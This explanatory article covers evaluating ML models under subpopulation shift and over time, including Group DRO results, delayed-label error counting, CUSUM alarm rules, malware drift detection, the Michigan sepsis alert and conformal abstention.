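Later studies have reduced the need for group labels in training. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts pretrained models for tabular data. Across five benchmarks, its method averaged 72.57% worst-group accuracy with estimated groups and 73.66% with true groups, compared with 71.79% for Group DRO with true groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) presents a method that uses group labels only in validation and matches or beats several methods that also use them in training.

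Most of these comparisons still need group labels at some stage. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used worst-group accuracy to choose the final version of every method it compared, including those that train without group labels. Choosing this way is hard when a group has only a few validation cases. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) argues that earlier tests overestimated how robust such methods are in practice, because the validation data in those tests made tuning artificially easy. It tests Group DRO, DFR and other methods with little data, and with very few minority cases in the validation set.

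Group DRO can still make a large difference. In an income-prediction task where the training and test data differed, *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) measured a worst-group accuracy of 8% for ordinary training and 56% for Group DRO. The paper's own method, which allows for uncertainty about each group's distribution, reached 61%, but the Group DRO figure varies by about 4 points between runs and its own by about 6.

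A repair may also fail when the group itself changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* altered the mix of cases within the minority groups of Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. Most earlier methods lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. On CelebA, one method had scored slightly better than the paper's own on the original data, but its score fell by about 34.7% after the change. The researchers constructed these shifts, so the results don't show how quickly a group changes in real use.

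### Groups and years in one study

Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, tested both groups and years. They leave eight pretrained language models unchanged and learn only how much weight to give each model's predictions. Their method, RSE, limits how quickly the combined loss can rise as the mix of classes departs from the original one:

loss under mix q ≤ τ + κ × D(q, original mix)

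Here τ is a target loss, D measures how different the two mixes are, and κ is the "fragility" that the method minimises. The formula covers changes in how common each class is, but not changes in the relation between a text and its class.

The researchers measured performance on groups with CivilComments, the toxic comment dataset from WILDS, using eight identities. To measure performance across years, they used HuffPost headlines, setting the weights on headlines from 2012 to 2015 and testing on those from 2016 to 2018. The last row of the table gives the best single model for each column.

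| Weights chosen by | Comments, all | Comments, worst group | Headlines, all | Headlines, worst year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 70.1% | 56.8% | 78.1% | 76.8% |
| Group DRO | 70.6% | 57.7% | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| RSE | 72.1% | 59.7% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| Best single model | 71.6% | 58.6% | 78.2% | 76.9% |

RSE is the best in every column, but it leads the best single model by only 1.1 points on the worst group and 0.3 on the worst year. Group DRO came second among the six trained ensembles on the worst group and last on the worst year. It appears to have treated classes as groups, so this may not test Group DRO with identity labels. The single models also rank differently on the two measures. Phi-3.5-mini had the highest worst-group accuracy on comments, but its worst-year accuracy on headlines was 70.9%, six points below the best model's.

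The headline test also provides little evidence about ageing. RSE's accuracy rose from 77.2% in 2016 to 81.0% in 2018, whereas accuracy in Wild-Time fell after the cutoff. All eight language models came out years after the last headline, so only the ensemble weights date from before the cutoff.

Cetinkaya and colleagues measured groups and years on separate data sets, so their results can't show whether a gain for one group lasts. A test of that needs dated cases with group labels, such as the satellite images in WILDS or the malware families in LAMDA:

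1. Train an ordinary model and a repaired one on the same data up to a cutoff, and choose their settings without later cases.
2. Freeze both models.
3. Measure both on the same cases from the group, first on held-out cases from the training period and then in each later period.
4. Subtract the repaired model's error rate from the ordinary model's to get the gain in each period.
5. Repeat with other cutoffs and training runs, and report the other groups as well.

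Testing both models on the same cases makes the comparison more precise. Suppose each period has 200 cases from the group. At launch, the repaired model is right on 40 cases that the ordinary model gets wrong, and wrong on 10 that the ordinary model gets right. The repair therefore raises accuracy by 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 22. A year later the counts are 30 and 20, so the gain is 5 points. The 10-point fall in the gain has a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 19.5, which barely excludes zero, so there is just enough evidence to conclude that the repair has lost some of its effect. With 50 cases per period, the same fall could not be distinguished from chance.

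### Counting errors when labels arrive late

After launch, the evaluator should record each week how many cases each group has, how many of them have labels, and how many of the labeled cases the model got wrong. The case counts are available immediately and can show that a rare group is growing. The evaluator should count each error in the week the model made the prediction, even if the label arrives months later. Otherwise a batch of old labels can look like a sudden decline in performance.

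Early labels can also be unrepresentative. If a model predicts readmission within 15 days, a hospital learns almost immediately about a patient who returns on day 2, but must wait until day 15 to know that another patient has not returned. After one week, nearly all the known outcomes are readmissions. The evaluator should wait until a week's labels are nearly complete before calculating that week's error rate.

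Sometimes people label only the cases that the model flagged. The evaluator can then count false alarms but not missed cases. To estimate the number of missed cases, the evaluator also needs labels for a random sample of the unflagged cases.

### How long an alarm takes

A lower alarm threshold detects a rise in errors sooner but raises more false alarms. Suppose a group has 10 labelled cases a week and its error rate rises from 10% to 20%, so the average goes from one error a week to two. The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single week has too many errors.

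A more efficient rule keeps a running total, called a cumulative sum or CUSUM. Each week, the evaluator adds that week's number of errors to the total and subtracts 1.5, which is halfway between the old and new averages. If the total falls below zero, the evaluator resets it to zero. If it reaches 4, the evaluator investigates. With 2, 3, 1, 3, 2 and 2 errors in successive weeks, the total goes from 0.5 to 2, 1.5, 3, 3.5 and 4. The evaluator therefore investigates in the sixth week, although no single week looks alarming.

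| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more errors in one week | 14 weeks | 3.1 weeks |
| 4 or more errors in one week | 78 weeks | 8.3 weeks |
| Running total reaches 4 | 178 weeks | 7.6 weeks |

The running total raises fewer than half as many false alarms as the four-error rule and is slightly faster. Its average delay is 7.6 weeks, assuming the total is zero when the rise begins, whereas the earlier power calculation required 200 cases per period, or 20 weeks, to compare two periods reliably. The delay is shorter partly because the running total treats the original 10% as known, and partly because 7.6 weeks is an average, so some delays will be much longer.

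If labels take four weeks to arrive, the average delay grows to nearly 12 weeks. At one extra error a week, the model will have made about 12 extra errors in the group by then. If the error rate jumped to 40%, even the four-error rule would detect the change in only 1.6 weeks on average, plus the wait for labels.

The frequency of false alarms also depends on the original error rate. If that rate was really 13% rather than 10%, a difference that 200 test cases could easily miss, the four-error rule would raise an alarm about every 32 weeks even if the model's performance never changed. False alarms also add up across groups, so the running totals for 40 independent groups would produce one every four or five weeks. The evaluator can raise the threshold, which lengthens the delay in detecting a real decline, or treat each alarm as a reason to label more cases from that group.

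*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) defines detection delay as the number of weeks between the start of a significant performance drop and the alarm. It compares alarms at the same false-alarm rate, which matters because lowering the threshold can make any alarm faster.

### Warning signs without labels

When labels arrive too late, an evaluator can look for changes in the inputs or in the model itself. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) tested whether such changes predict a loss of accuracy. They trained a new decision tree in each two-month window to separate one malware family from harmless software, then measured how much its rules differed from those of the previous window's tree.

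Accuracy stayed around 98% for four of the six families but fell to 60% in the middle of the year for one called wacatac, even though the researchers kept retraining the trees. No measure of change behaved the same way across families. One had a correlation of 0.8 with the next accuracy change for wacatac and −0.85 for another family, cosmu. An alarm based on that measure might therefore work for one family and mislead for the other. Each correlation is based on only a few windows, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

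The results were more consistent when the trees had to separate two similar families. The best measure then had positive correlations for all six families, though they ranged from 0.09 to 0.81. Shorter windows didn't help. When Kalný and colleagues used two-week windows to separate malware from harmless software, the highest average correlation was only 0.109. They studied only the six largest families in their data, each with more than 25,000 samples, so signals for rare families would probably be even weaker.

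Jurečková and Jureček (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, report a much better result, with 92.08% accuracy at detecting drift in six families. But they created the drift with a program that alters malware until it evades a detector. Such changes are easier to date and may be easier to detect than the gradual ones in real families. Label-free measures are best used to decide which cases to label first, after checking them against each family's history.

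### The sepsis alert and distinct periods

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an automatic alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients, and the alert was producing too many false alarms. Fever and rapid breathing can be signs of sepsis, but they are also common in COVID-19, so patients with these signs no longer had the same risk of sepsis as before.

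A hospital can see a jump in alerts per patient without waiting for labels. Clinicians then need to review a sample of the alerts, because more patients may really have sepsis. Switching off the alert stops the false alarms but also removes it for patients on whom it still works. If results by group show the problem only in patients with suspected COVID-19, the hospital could restrict the alert just for them.

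Fernández-Narro and colleagues give similar advice for abrupt shifts. They recommend urgently reviewing the model, then recalibrating or retraining it if new data are available, and restricting or freezing automated decision support until it is safe again. When records fall into distinct periods, they recommend validating the model and reporting its performance separately for each period. A move into a new period should count as a monitoring event, after which developers should recalibrate the model, switch to one built for that period, or revalidate it before unrestricted use.

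Their library, dashi, helps find such periods by measuring the distance between the input distributions of different months, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In a rare group, two months can look different just because each has few cases. The evaluator can check for this by shuffling the dates within the group and recalculating the distances.

A model sometimes performs better in a new period. Fernández-Narro and colleagues also studied 2.57 million emergency calls in the Valencian region of Spain between 2014 and 2025. Protocols and record systems changed at the end of 2014, which made models trained on the earliest calls the least accurate on later ones. In 2020, however, performance improved whichever years the models had trained on. The researchers attribute this to lockdowns, which reduced the variety of emergencies and made the remaining ones easier to classify. The same pandemic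 made a sepsis alert in Michigan unreliable. Evaluators can tell whether a change has helped or harmed a model only by measuring its errors for each group.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar cases

A model can also abstain when a case looks unfamiliar and pass it to a person. In one method, conformal rejection, the developer calculates how unusual each of, say, 1,000 earlier cases from a class looks for that class. If a new case is predicted to belong to the class but looks more unusual than 990 of those cases, only about 1% of familiar cases would look as strange. With a limit of 5%, the model would abstain. It would also abstain on about 5% of familiar cases, so the limit depends on how many cases staff can review.

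Alharbi and Syed use this method to flag individual malware files for review, and run separate tests on each week's files to detect wider changes. Their flag depends only on the detector's score. If a new family closely resembles harmless software, the detector can be confidently wrong and the file won't look unusual. Abstention therefore can't replace labelling a random sample of the cases the model accepts.

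Abstention can also make a group's accuracy look better than it is. Suppose the model gets 40 of a group's 100 cases wrong. If it then abstains on 50 of the 100 cases, including 30 of the errors, the error rate on the cases it still answers falls from 40% to 20%, but half the group now depends on a person being available. The evaluator should report the share of cases answered for each group next to the error rate, and check how accurate people are on the rest.
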